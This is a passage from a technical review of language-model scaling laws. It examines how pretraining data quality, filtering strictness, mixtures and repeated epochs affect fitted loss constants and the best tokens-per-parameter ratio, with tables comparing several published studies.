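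The two descriptions are hard to tell apart within the range of the experiments. The next table compares the floor and data term of the Common Crawl fit, 1.42 + 4200/D^0.321, with an alternative that has a much lower floor, 0.30 + 805/D^0.233. Both columns leave out the size penalty.

| Tokens | Loss with floor 1.42 | Loss with floor 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.84 | 6.74 |
| 5 billion | 4.65 | 4.73 |
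| 10 billion | 4.01 | 4.07 |
| 20 billion | 3.49 | 3.50 |
| 40 billion | 3.08 | 3.03 |
| 15.6 trillion | 1.66 | 0.98 |

Up to 40 billion tokens, the curves differ by less than 2 percent. At the size of Llama's corpus, their losses differ by 0.68, which is a huge gap for a language model. With the size penalty unchanged, the best ratio at the compute of Llama 3.1 405B is about 140 tokens per parameter for the curve with the high floor and about 1,700 for the curve with the low floor. A wrong floor can therefore shift the best ratio twelvefold for the same text. If the size term made up the missing amount instead, α would fall and the ratio would shift the other way.

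Several papers have found the floor hard to estimate. In *Skaling* (2026), the other coefficients shift to offset changes in the floor, so many different solutions fit almost equally well. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, the floor could lie anywhere from 0 to about 0.2, offset by changes in β, with almost no effect on the quality of the fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the floor the hardest constant to identify, because doing so requires runs with both a large model and a large amount of text, which are the most expensive.

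The Apple study contains an example too. The fits for SciQ, a set of science questions, gave the following floors and exponents on Nemotron-CC:

| Share of pool kept by BETR-Core | Floor (bits per byte) | β |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 10 percent | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 30 percent | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 0.27 |

Taken literally, the fits imply that filtering nearly triples the exponent. But the floor and the exponent fall together, as they would if one were compensating for the other, and a floor of zero is possible only if some model could predict every answer with certainty.

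QualityPajama's low floors seem to come from the fits and not from the text. The least filtered of its five corpora is Common Crawl text selected only by perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is to a reference model. Its floor is 0.35, compared with 1.42 for unfiltered Common Crawl. It seems unlikely that this one filter lowered the floor by more than 1 when all the later filters together changed it by less than half as much. The amount of training is a more plausible cause, because the fits for unfiltered text included runs of up to 200 billion tokens, while those for filtered text stopped at 40 billion.

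*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is a companion study by largely the same group, using the same kinds of rewritten text. It found the highest floor for unfiltered Common Crawl and the second highest for pure question-and-answer text. In the QualityPajama fits, however, both have lower floors than a mixture of the two. If the ranking depends on which runs are included in the fit, the floors are not a reliable property of the text.

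### Whether the appendix settles the matter

Ardalani and colleagues noticed that their fitted floors were unstable and examined the problem in an appendix. They fitted a scaling law to each of the 299 combinations of the 23 corpora and 13 test sets, using about 40 runs per combination. In 59 percent of the combinations, the fitted floor was below 0.1, a value they call incompatible with theory. Such low floors appeared in 82 percent of combinations with fewer than 30 runs and 26 percent of those with more than 45. They were also far more common on specialized test sets, such as code and academic papers, than on books and general web text. Even when the test text came from the training corpus, the floor fell to zero unless the fit included models with at least 2 billion parameters and runs on at least 5 billion tokens.

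Their solution was to add a penalty to the fit that pulls the floor toward a target value:

E_target = 0.05 × (H + K) × ln 2.

H is the entropy of the token frequencies in the test text, measured in bits. It is high when many tokens are about equally common. K measures how much those frequencies differ from the ones in the training text. The researchers chose the factor of 0.05 empirically. With the penalty, only 3.3 percent of the floors stayed below 0.1. The other constants still differed between filters, and Ardalani and colleagues concluded that these differences reflect the text and are not solely artifacts of the fit.

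The appendix shows that the differences remain when the floor is small but above zero. It can't show whether they would remain with a floor of about 1.4, because the target is far too low. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, H can't exceed 17 bits, so it adds at most 0.59 to the target. H and K together would have to total 41 bits for the target to reach 1.42. The penalty therefore replaces floors near zero with other low floors, and β can still compensate for the remaining error. The researchers also tried a Bayesian method, and in one version they fixed the floor at 95 percent of the lowest observed loss. That version could have been a useful test, but the method predicted held-out losses so badly that its results are uninformative.

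Even the stabilized fits leave a lot of uncertainty. They explain 92 percent of the variance in held-out losses, so a typical error is about 28 percent of the losses' standard deviation. In the example with two floors, over the range up to 40 billion tokens, that would be an error of about 0.37, more than three times the largest difference between the curves. For 16 percent of the combinations, the uncertainty in the predicted loss was at least as large as the prediction itself.

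Several of the filters kept a consistent order across test sets, which suggests a real effect, since random errors in measuring the loss would not produce that consistency. But the losses on every test set came from the same trained models, so a flaw in the training runs would affect all of them. The agreement was also weaker across all 14 filtered corpora, with an average correlation of only 0.32 between their rankings by β on different test sets.

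### Differences in testing, training and fitting

Apple's researchers calculated the best ratio from held-out text of the same kind as the training text, which makes the floor easier to estimate. The Meta team mostly tested on other kinds of text, which is closer to what a developer cares about but makes the constants less stable. The choice of test can also affect the true optimum. For unfiltered Nemotron-CC at 10^21 FLOP, Apple's constants give about 10 tokens per parameter on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and about 5 on ARC-Easy, a twofold difference that is still far smaller than the 182-fold one.

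The Meta team's batch size was also poorly suited to its short runs. Every QualityPajama run used batches of about 1 million tokens, so a run of 100 million tokens adjusted the parameters only about 100 times. Apple's researchers set the batch size for each run with an earlier formula for the size above which learning suffers, about 22.9 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. That formula gives a limit of roughly 130,000 tokens per batch for a run of 100 million tokens, and a batch of 1 million is too large for any run shorter than about 7.5 billion tokens. The short runs probably ended with higher losses than necessary, which would distort the text exponent and therefore the floor.

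The fitting methods made this worse. For its main results, the Meta team minimized squared errors in the loss, so the runs with the highest losses, usually the shortest ones, had the most influence. The Apple team fitted the logarithm of the loss with a method that limits the influence of outliers, tried many starting values, and repeated the fit on 4,000 random resamplings of the runs to measure the uncertainty. Apple's constants are still imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for β of 0.30 to 0.38 on unfiltered Nemotron-CC.

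Cleaning web text does not generally cause a large drift in the best ratio, and the clearest evidence comes from the thousandfold range of compute that Apple studied. Four of the five filtered QualityPajama corpora have drift exponents between 0.33 and 0.40, which would raise the best ratio 10- to 16-fold over that range. Apple's researchers saw no significant trend, and they could hardly have missed one so large. They could have missed an exponent of 0.05, which would raise the ratio only 1.4-fold. Some particular filter might still cause a strong drift, since Apple's corpora were not the same as Meta's. The Apple result also doesn't establish that the ratio stays at 10 to 12 at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 6,000 times the compute of the largest run in Apple's scaling-law fits.

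Researchers can avoid estimating the floor by training models of different sizes with the same compute and finding the one with the lowest loss, as in the second Chinchilla method. The floor adds the same amount to every loss in the comparison, so it can't change which model size is best. Marin (2025), an open model-development project, has released 85 to 88 models trained this way for each of three corpora: Nemotron, CommonPile and DCLM-Baseline.

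### Deduplication, mixtures and filter strength

The uncertain floors also affect QualityPajama's most striking efficiency claim. Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates, which left 83 percent of the text, made training 100 times as compute-efficient. If the duplicates had merely been useless, removing them would have made training about 1.2 times as efficient (1/0.83). Duplicates may also do harm, for instance by causing a model to memorize them, but the harm would have to be enormous to explain a hundredfold gain.

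The printed constants give a smaller gain of about 20-fold at the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that gain comes from the floor, which drops from 0.50 to 0.05 after deduplication. If the floor stayed at 0.50 and the deduplicated corpus kept its other constants, the gain would be about twofold. The reported figures for removing near-duplicates are also hard to reconcile. The researchers found that the loosest setting needed a tenth of the compute of exact deduplication, which would imply a 1,000-fold gain over no deduplication, but they report 300-fold. They may have read the figures off the curves at different losses. Deduplication probably helps, but these experiments do not establish by how much.

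The finding that mixtures of natural and rewritten text beat either alone is better supported. The fits for these corpora include longer runs, and their floors are close together, between 1.41 and 1.53. For question-and-answer rewrites at 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about the size of the largest run, the constants give a loss of 2.56 when rewrites make up two thirds of the text, 2.73 when they make up all of it and 3.22 for natural text alone. At the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the constants give the lowest loss for the corpus with one third rewrites. This change in the best mixture is much less certain, because it depends on a difference of 0.12 between two fitted floors. The best ratios for these corpora at Llama's compute lie between about 80 and 600, a sevenfold spread that is still wide but far smaller than the one that the constants of the filtered corpora imply.

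Ardalani and colleagues also found that the loss curves of different corpora often cross, so the best corpus in a small experiment may not be the best for a large model. They advise developers to test text at or near the scale at which they will use it. The crossing points in their charts are unreliable for the same reasons as the ratios, but Apple's experiments on filter strength support the general idea.

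Apple's researchers compared four BETR-Core selections from Nemotron-CC, which kept the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of the tokens. Below 10^21 FLOP, the strictest filter gave the highest benchmark accuracy. Around 10^22 FLOP, keeping 10 percent was best, and beyond 10^23 FLOP the fits favored keeping 30 percent. They summarized the trend as

F = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep. By this formula, ten times the compute calls for keeping about 1.8 times as much of the pool.

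A shortage of text can't explain the trend, because even the top 3 percent of Nemotron-CC contains about 190 billion tokens, more than the longest run in this comparison used. The researchers suggest that large models can learn from text that is noisier but more diverse, while small models need a narrower selection. Model size seems to matter more than training length. When the researchers kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only added tokens, the best percentage rose much more slowly, in proportion to D^0.13.

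Curves don't always cross, however. When every method kept the top 10 percent, BETR-Core had the highest average accuracy on its ten target benchmarks at every level of compute.

The best percentage of data to keep rose with compute in both pools, but the rate of increase is less certain. In DCLM-RefinedWeb, the percentage grew only as C^0.14, and the fitted optimum at 10^23 FLOP was 10 percent, compared with 30 percent in Nemotron-CC. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest run in the fits used 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Extending the two formulas to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B would mean keeping practically all of Nemotron-CC but less than a quarter of DCLM-RefinedWeb.

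## Experiments that measure quality and choose how strictly to filter

Researchers can add a measure of text quality to a single formula instead of fitting a separate formula to each corpus. These formulas can predict the loss for new mixtures of text fairly well, but none of the studies that produced them measured how the best number of tokens per parameter changes with quality. The formulas are more useful for deciding how much of a pool of text to keep. A strict filter usually suits a short training run, but a looser one works better when the run is so long that it would have to repeat the strictly filtered text many times.

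### Adding noise in measured amounts

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality variable Q, which lies between 0 and 1, to the loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^δ).

They set Q by damaging a known share of the documents, so Q = 0.75 means a quarter of them are damaged. One task was predicting the next token in C4 web text, where they replaced half the tokens of each damaged document with random ones. The other was translating English into German, where they blanked out half the tokens of each damaged sentence pair. For each task, they used one small model, seven levels of quality from 1 down to 0.5, and three amounts of text, and ran every combination three times, for 63 runs.

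The fitted δ was 0.40 for web text and 0.17 for translation. Because both values are below 1, the researchers call the effect sublinear, meaning that the effective amount of text shrinks less than in proportion to Q. But δ describes the effect on the loss. To find the effect on tokens, Q has to go inside the power of β:

B/(D^β Q^δ) = B/(Q^(δ/β) D)^β.

Each token is therefore worth Q^(δ/β) clean tokens. The exponent δ/β is 1.01 for web text, where the fitted β is 0.396, and 0.69 for translation, where it is 0.250. Damaging half the documents leaves 50 percent of the effective tokens for web text and 62 percent for translation, so the loss is less than proportional to the damage only for translation. In the web text, the model learned almost nothing from the half-scrambled documents.

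The researchers tested only one model size. If the formula held at every size, damaging half of the web documents would roughly double the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but their longest runs suggest that the formula is incomplete. At 100 million and 1 billion tokens, damaging half the documents raised the loss by about as much as the formula predicts, but at 10 billion tokens it raised the loss by 0.087 instead of the predicted 0.050. The small model may have used some of its capacity on the noise, which would increase the size penalty as well as the text penalty. The exponent δ also depends on how well the training works, and fell to 0.04 when the learning rate was 100 times lower.

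### Diversity, redundancy and repetition

An earlier formula tried to measure quality from the text itself. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, defined effective tokens as

D_e = D × exp(c₁V + c₂S).

V stands for diversity, measured by the gzip compression ratio that Pandey used. S stands for "syntheticity", which is high when an existing chat model can easily predict the text, as it can with text that a language model wrote. The researchers trained over 200 models of 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the formula to their average accuracy on eight reasoning tests. Predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.83, though on the same runs used for the fit.

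The fitted constants were −12.8 for diversity and 0.64 for syntheticity. Taken literally, they imply that text whose compression ratio is higher by 0.05 is worth only about half as many tokens. Diversity is unlikely to do so much harm. The study used random web pages, pages selected for their similarity to the tests, and paraphrases by a language model. The paraphrases were both the least diverse and the most synthetic, so the fit can hardly separate the two properties. The models were also trained on their text for roughly 10 to 48 epochs, and the formula has no term for repetition, which may favor some corpora over others.

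Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that redundant text makes returns diminish faster. They trained over 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured redundancy as density, by representing documents as points in space, grouping the points into clusters and dividing the number of documents by the volume the clusters spanned. The Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text, had a density of 0.64. Removing duplicates lowered it to 0.56, and selecting documents from sparse regions lowered it to 0.47. Models improved more slowly on the denser text.

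Chen and colleagues then multiplied the size and text penalties by factors that grow during long runs. At 500 billion tokens, their formula predicted the loss with an average error of 0.16 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the standard formula. At 5 billion tokens, the standard formula was slightly better. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy, because the added factors also account for overtraining, which the researchers consider the other cause of slowing returns. Their theoretical argument is also flawed, because it makes the information gained from n samples proportional to a negative power of n, which implies that a model would get worse with more text. They may have meant the information gained from each new sample.

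Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, treat quality and repetition as separate variables. The researchers, at ByteDance, scored 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text with two classifiers and sorted it into six bands, from the top 5 percent to the bottom 20 percent. Their formula adds up the information a model gains from each band:

I = Σ f_i U_i log D × (1 − e^(−λk_i/log D)).

U_i is the number of unique tokens used from band i, k_i is the number of times the model trains on them, and f_i is the amount of information per token. In the fit, f_i falls by about 60 percent from each band to the next. λ rises with model size and sets how quickly a model learns from the text and how soon repetition stops helping. The loss is 3.74 × I^(−0.044). It is derived from accuracy on five benchmarks, so it isn't comparable with other losses in this subject.

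The researchers fitted these constants to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. They then predicted the loss for other mixtures and larger models, including one with 7 billion parameters trained on 425 billion tokens. The average error was 0.15 percent and the largest was 0.96 percent. These small errors in the loss correspond to much larger errors in I. Doubling I lowers the loss by only 3 percent, so an error of 0.96 percent in the loss corresponds to an error of roughly a quarter in I. For 25 random mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.76, which is high enough to rule out poor mixtures but not to rank similar ones.

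All 27 runs used 3.6 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. They can therefore help a developer choose the text for a given model, but they can't show whether a developer with better text should train a larger model.

### How much of the pool to keep

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) made the case for adjusting a filter to the length of training. They trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and runs of 32 million to 640 million examples, counting repeats. In a run of 128 million examples, a popular filter that keeps the best 10 percent of pairs raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, when the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool did better.

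The researchers also tried several thresholds, and looser filters did better in longer runs when they ranked pairs by how well the caption matched the image. *Scaling Laws for Data Quality*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives the best share to keep as 10 percent for 32 million examples, 30 percent for 128 million and 40 percent for 640 million. When the ranking ignored text in the image, the best share according to the fitted curves was 10 percent up to about 100 million examples, 20 percent up to 350 million and 30 percent beyond that.

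Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the model learning less from each pass over the same pairs. After four passes, another pass over the best tenth of the pool helped less than a first pass over the fourth-best tenth. The exact thresholds may not carry over to language models, because these image models learn by comparing each pair with many others. A pool ten times as large allows a hundred times as many comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues note that with a larger pool, unfiltered data might take longer to catch up with filtered data.

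Language models seem to tolerate a fair amount of repetition before a looser filter becomes better. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared the web corpus RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, which is roughly its best tenth. At several compute budgets, ten passes over the smaller corpus gave better benchmark results than one pass over the larger, but only with stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization. For models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, the average score was 0.550 with one pass over DCLM-Baseline text. With ten passes over a tenth as much text, it was 0.489 at the standard weight decay and 0.523 when weight decay was doubled.

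In a German test with 350-million-parameter models, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) likewise found that 3.6 passes over a strictly filtered corpus beat a single pass over more varied text.

Both results are consistent with the image study, where the unfiltered pool needed about 35 repetitions to catch up. Fang and colleagues expected strict filtering to perform worse than looser filtering if text became much scarcer relative to compute. They also found that the strictly filtered text could be repeated more often before its advantage disappeared when models were trained on more tokens per parameter. The best model size may therefore be smaller with strict filtering than with loose filtering, although the study did not search for it.

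In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to 670 million tokens of Common Crawl. The filters kept between 2 percent and 50 percent of the text. They trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, for as many passes as seemed useful. Models with at least 330 million parameters reached their lowest loss on the unfiltered text, given enough training. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, even after 100 billion training tokens.

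Filtering can still be useful at present budgets. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from pools of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate that an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens might overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP, about 26,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

It is less clear whether large runs need looser filters even when they don't repeat text. The Apple study of data matching found that they do, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for random variation between runs. It attributed the difference to Apple's extrapolation. For now, repetition is the stronger reason to loosen a filter in a long run.

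### Mixing scarce and plentiful text

Developers can repeat a small, valuable corpus and fill the rest of the training run with fresh, ordinary text, instead of using a single threshold. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using over 2,000 runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was, for example, German, mathematics or highly rated web pages.

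Suppose that a share h of the training tokens comes from a scarce corpus of U unique tokens, so the model reads that corpus k = hD/U times. The effective number of tokens is

D_e = (1 − h)D + vU[1 + R(1 − e^(−(k−1)/R))].

The first term counts the fresh, ordinary tokens in full. In the second, v is the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one, and R sets how fast repetition loses value. However often the model rereads the scarce corpus, the repeats can never be worth more than R fresh passes. For a model of fixed size, the loss on text like the scarce corpus is then

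L = E + B/D_e^β + ch,

where the last term is a small penalty for giving the scarce text a larger share.

The best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance of repetition to the ordinary text, which keeps supplying new material and delays overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German text was 9.5 percent for the smallest model and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million parameters.

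The formula is useful but far from exact. In the median case, its predicted mixture wasted 26 percent of the training tokens compared with the best mixture. The mixture predicted by a formula that counted repeated tokens as new wasted 88 percent. The formula's predictions were weaker for a model larger than those used in the fit, explaining 65 percent of the weighted variance in loss for German and 73 percent for mathematics.

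Sedova and colleagues also varied how strictly they filtered the scarce text. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, web pages from roughly the top 5 percent gave the lowest loss. After that, pages from the top 10 percent did better, and by 30 billion tokens they gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 percent. The test text was the classifier's training examples of good text, which should have favored strict filters, so the result is fairly strong evidence for loosening them in longer runs.

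InfoLaw gives similar advice. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a pool of 500 billion tokens, its best mixture for a run of 300 billion tokens repeats the top 5 percent of the pool about 7 times and takes almost everything else from the next 15 percent. For a run of 1 trillion tokens, it repeats the top 5 percent about 16 times and takes a fifth of the training tokens from the band just below the top 20 percent. The researchers calculated these mixtures but did not test them with training runs.

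### A strict and a loose filter at two budgets

Suppose a developer has a pool of 400 billion tokens. A loose filter keeps half of it, 200 billion tokens. A strict filter keeps the best tenth of those, 20 billion tokens, and each is worth twice as much as the average token in the loose selection. This factor of 2 is somewhat below the compute multiplier of 2.6 that Apple's researchers measured for DCLM-Baseline. Suppose also that repeats lose value as in the formula above, with R set to 15 for illustration. The corrected Chinchilla constants then give these best splits:

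| Compute (FLOP) | Filter | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Passes | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Strict | 15.6 | 107 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 2.110 |
| 10^22 | Loose | 9.0 | 185 | 0.9 | 21 | 2.141 |
| 10^24 | Strict | 349 | 478 | 24 | 1.4 | 1.973 |
| 10^24 | Loose | 122 | 1,366 | 6.8 | 11 | 1.965 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the strict filter is better, even though the model reads the filtered text about five times. It could match the loose filter's loss with a little over half the compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the loose filter is better because further passes over the strictly filtered text add little. The loose filter could then match the strict filter's loss with less than three quarters of the compute.

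At the larger budget, a mixture does slightly better. The remaining 180 billion tokens in the loose selection are worth 0.89 each, so after about 13 passes over the best 20 billion tokens, a first pass over the rest is more valuable than another pass over the best. If the 122-billion-parameter model trains on the best 20 billion about 18 times and the rest between 5 and 6 times, the loss is 1.963. At 10^22 FLOP, the model makes fewer than 13 passes over the best tokens, so the strict selection alone is the better choice.

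The model sizes in the table are less reliable than the ranking of the filters. The calculation assumes that repetition never raises the loss and that repeated data loses value equally fast for small and large models. Sedova and colleagues found that repetition can raise the loss and that large models overfit sooner. A model with 349 billion parameters trained for 24 passes over 20 billion tokens would therefore probably do worse than calculated. Correcting for these effects would favor smaller models, and the loose filter would become the better choice at a lower budget than calculated.

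### Laboratory noise and real web text

Adding noise to clean text lets researchers control how much of it is bad, which they can't do with a web crawl. They can therefore measure how much a given kind of damage harms a given model, but the result depends on both the kind of damage and the model.

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to their 670 million tokens of web text: random strings of made-up words, and additional web pages with their words in random order. Both harmed the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them. The exception was the largest dose, eight times the size of the original pool, where it had not yet caught up. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together, and a larger model can apparently use that information while learning not to confuse the pages with ordinary prose.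 A single value of Q can't describe such text, because its effect depends on the size of the model.

These results concern the lowest loss a model can reach with almost unlimited training. With a fixed training budget, junk also takes the place of better text, so removing the junk can help even if a large model would eventually learn something from it.

The web text that filters remove is also rarely random. One filter that Mohri and colleagues tested removed 72 percent of the pool because a classifier did not rate it as English. Such pages may be well written and still do little to improve a model's results on English tests. Other rejected pages contain advertisements, lists or repeated phrases, which are more predictable than random tokens.

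Subramanyam and colleagues supported their noise model by showing that damaged documents became steadily less similar in meaning to the originals. This confirms that the damage removes meaning, but it doesn't show that poor web pages lack meaning in the same way. For real corpora, they suggest estimating Q by combining several defect scores, with weights based on judgment or small trials. Q would then depend on those choices, and its exponent would have to be refitted.

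Fluent but false text would be a harder test than either kind of junk, because a model can't recognize it by its form. Mohri and colleagues expect such text could do harm, though they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

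## Experiments that repeat the same text

A second pass over a corpus improves a model nearly as much as new text would, and training for three or four passes is only slightly worse than training on the same amount of new text. Researchers disagree about how to use compute beyond that. Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with a fixed corpus to add passes faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues advised larger models and fewer passes. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams fitted their formulas. The best tokens-per-parameter ratio also depends on how strongly the training method discourages memorization.

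### Effective tokens and the four-epoch result

Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, one of the web corpora that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. Their longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and they trained some small models for up to 1,500 passes over the same text.

In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters were each trained on 178 billion tokens. One saw only new text, and the other saw the same 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher. Models with 4.2 billion parameters also did about as well on 19 language tasks after four epochs as after one, with average scores of 22.8 and 22.1 on a scale where random guessing gets 0. The average fell to 20.6 with 14 epochs and to 15.2 with 44.

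The 0.5 percent increase in loss matters a little more than it sounds, because loss changes slowly at this scale. Based on constants that Lovelace and colleagues later fitted to the same set of runs, removing about 12 percent of the fresh text would have raised loss by the same amount.

To generalize from these runs, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

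D_e = U[1 + R(1 − e^(−(k−1)/R))].

Sedova and colleagues later applied the same expression to scarce text in a mixture. They fitted an R of 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 94 percent of the previous one. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.6, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4.

They treated parameters the same way. Each corpus has a best model size for a single pass, and parameters beyond that size lose value according to the same formula, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. Since extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs and require the same compute, most of the extra compute should go into epochs. For example, Galactica, a language model for science, has 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. For the same compute, the formula gives 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs, which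 would raise the ratio of training tokens to parameters, counting repeats, from about 4 to 34.

The researchers tested this advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The model sized with their formula had 27 percent fewer parameters than one sized with the Chinchilla rule, and it reached a lower loss.

However, the formula can't describe overfitting, in which a model memorizes details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Some of the researchers' models got worse with more epochs or more parameters, and they removed most of these runs before fitting the formula. They argued that a developer could stop training earlier or use a smaller model, and suspected that stronger regularization (settings that discourage memorization) would prevent overfitting.

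### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to account for overfitting. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, using 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the original formula to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the losses of the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The observed losses were higher than predicted. The gap grew faster than the number of extra epochs and was wider for larger models and smaller corpora.

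The simplest of their formulas has one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(kU)^β + P(k − 1)N/U.

The text penalty counts repeated tokens in full, and the last term adds the loss caused by memorization. In the standard runs, P was 0.023. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, three extra epochs add only 0.003 to the loss, while with one unique token per parameter, seven extra epochs add 0.16.

This formula explained 95 percent of the variance in loss among multi-epoch runs, compared with 58 percent for the effective-token formula fitted to the same runs. A version with three more exponents explained over 99 percent.

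The formula favors larger models because of how compute limits epochs. With C and U fixed, the product kN is also fixed at C/(6U), so the penalty equals

P[C/(6U²) − N/U],

which shrinks as N grows. A larger model memorizes more in each pass, but it also makes fewer passes, and the second effect is stronger. The version with more exponents strengthens this, since its penalty rises with the 1.68th power of the extra epochs and only the 1.35th power of model size. Beyond a certain budget, it gives a best number of epochs that falls as compute grows.

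The researchers then used each formula to choose a model for each of three combinations of text and compute, and trained those models. Perplexity here is e^L, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens (millions) | Compute (FLOP) | Formula | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Tokens per parameter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla | 280 | 12 | 11 | 25.31 |
| 250 | 5 × 10^18 | Effective tokens | 500 | 7 | 3.5 | 23.91 |
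| 250 | 5 × 10^18 | Overfitting penalty | 700 | 5 | 1.8 | 22.90 |
| 500 | 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 | 8 | 10 | 18.95 |
| 500 | 1 × 10^19 | Effective tokens | 550 | 6 | 5.5 | 18.65 |
| 500 | 1 × 10^19 | Overfitting penalty | 700 | 5 | 3.6 | 18.48 |
| 500 | 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 | 10 | 7.1 | 20.44 |
| 500 | 2 × 10^19 | Effective tokens | 950 | 7 | 3.7 | 19.34 |
| 500 | 2 × 10^19 | Overfitting penalty | 2,200 | 3 | 0.7 | 17.73 |

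The new formula selected the best model each time. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute made the models selected by the two older formulas worse, while the model selected by the new formula improved from 18.48 to 17.73. The last model it selected had 2.2 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model used in the fit, so the test required extrapolation.

However, the table gives one run per choice, and every run used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The best learning rate often varies with model size, so part of the differences may arise because the shared rate suited some models better than others.

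### Where the opposite advice came from

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the base constants in the 2023 formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted the two repetition constants to their own runs but had taken E, A, B, α and β from a fit to 54 data points from the Chinchilla study. Both teams trained on C4 but used different tokenizers and training code.

The borrowed constants explained only 71 percent of the variance in 29 runs without repetition, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99 percent. When Lovelace and colleagues used the new constants, the best-fitting decay constant for extra parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means extra parameters lose almost none of their value. The low value had mainly compensated for errors in the borrowed constants. With the correction, even the effective-token formula favors larger models and fewer epochs than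 the Chinchilla rule.

The smaller model's win in the 2023 test seems to conflict with this, but it is poor evidence that repetition favors small models. The constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 data imply that the best model for 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP of training on fresh text has about 5.5 billion parameters. The two models in the test had roughly 6.3 and 8.7 billion, so the smaller one was closer to the best size even without repetition.

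The penalty formula also fitted the 2023 runs better than the effective-token formula did, which suggests that its form is not specific to one laboratory's setup. The size of the penalty seems to depend on the setup, because P was 0.0029 on those runs, an eighth of its value on FineWeb.

In the earlier comparison of a strict and a loose filter at 10^24 FLOP, even this smaller value would add more than 1 to the loss with the strict filter. The extrapolation is too long to take that number literally, but the result strengthens the case for the loose filter.

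### What a second pass is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. They trained 175 models on web pages from Common Crawl, with 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs. For each model size, they also measured how the loss falls as the amount of fresh text grows. They could then read the number of effective tokens, D_e, for each repeated run off this curve. The average value of a repeated token is

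η = (D_e − U)/(D − U).

If two passes over 100 million tokens work as well as 190 million fresh tokens, for example, η is 0.9.

In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens (η). The exact figures are uncertain because the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences below 0.002 bits per byte. In a separate two-epoch run with 59 million parameters, an error of that size would have put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. Even so, the second-epoch estimates were close to 1 at every training length.

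Later epochs were worth less. Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count, k_c, as the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one. It follows

k_c ≈ 2.7(D/N)^0.24

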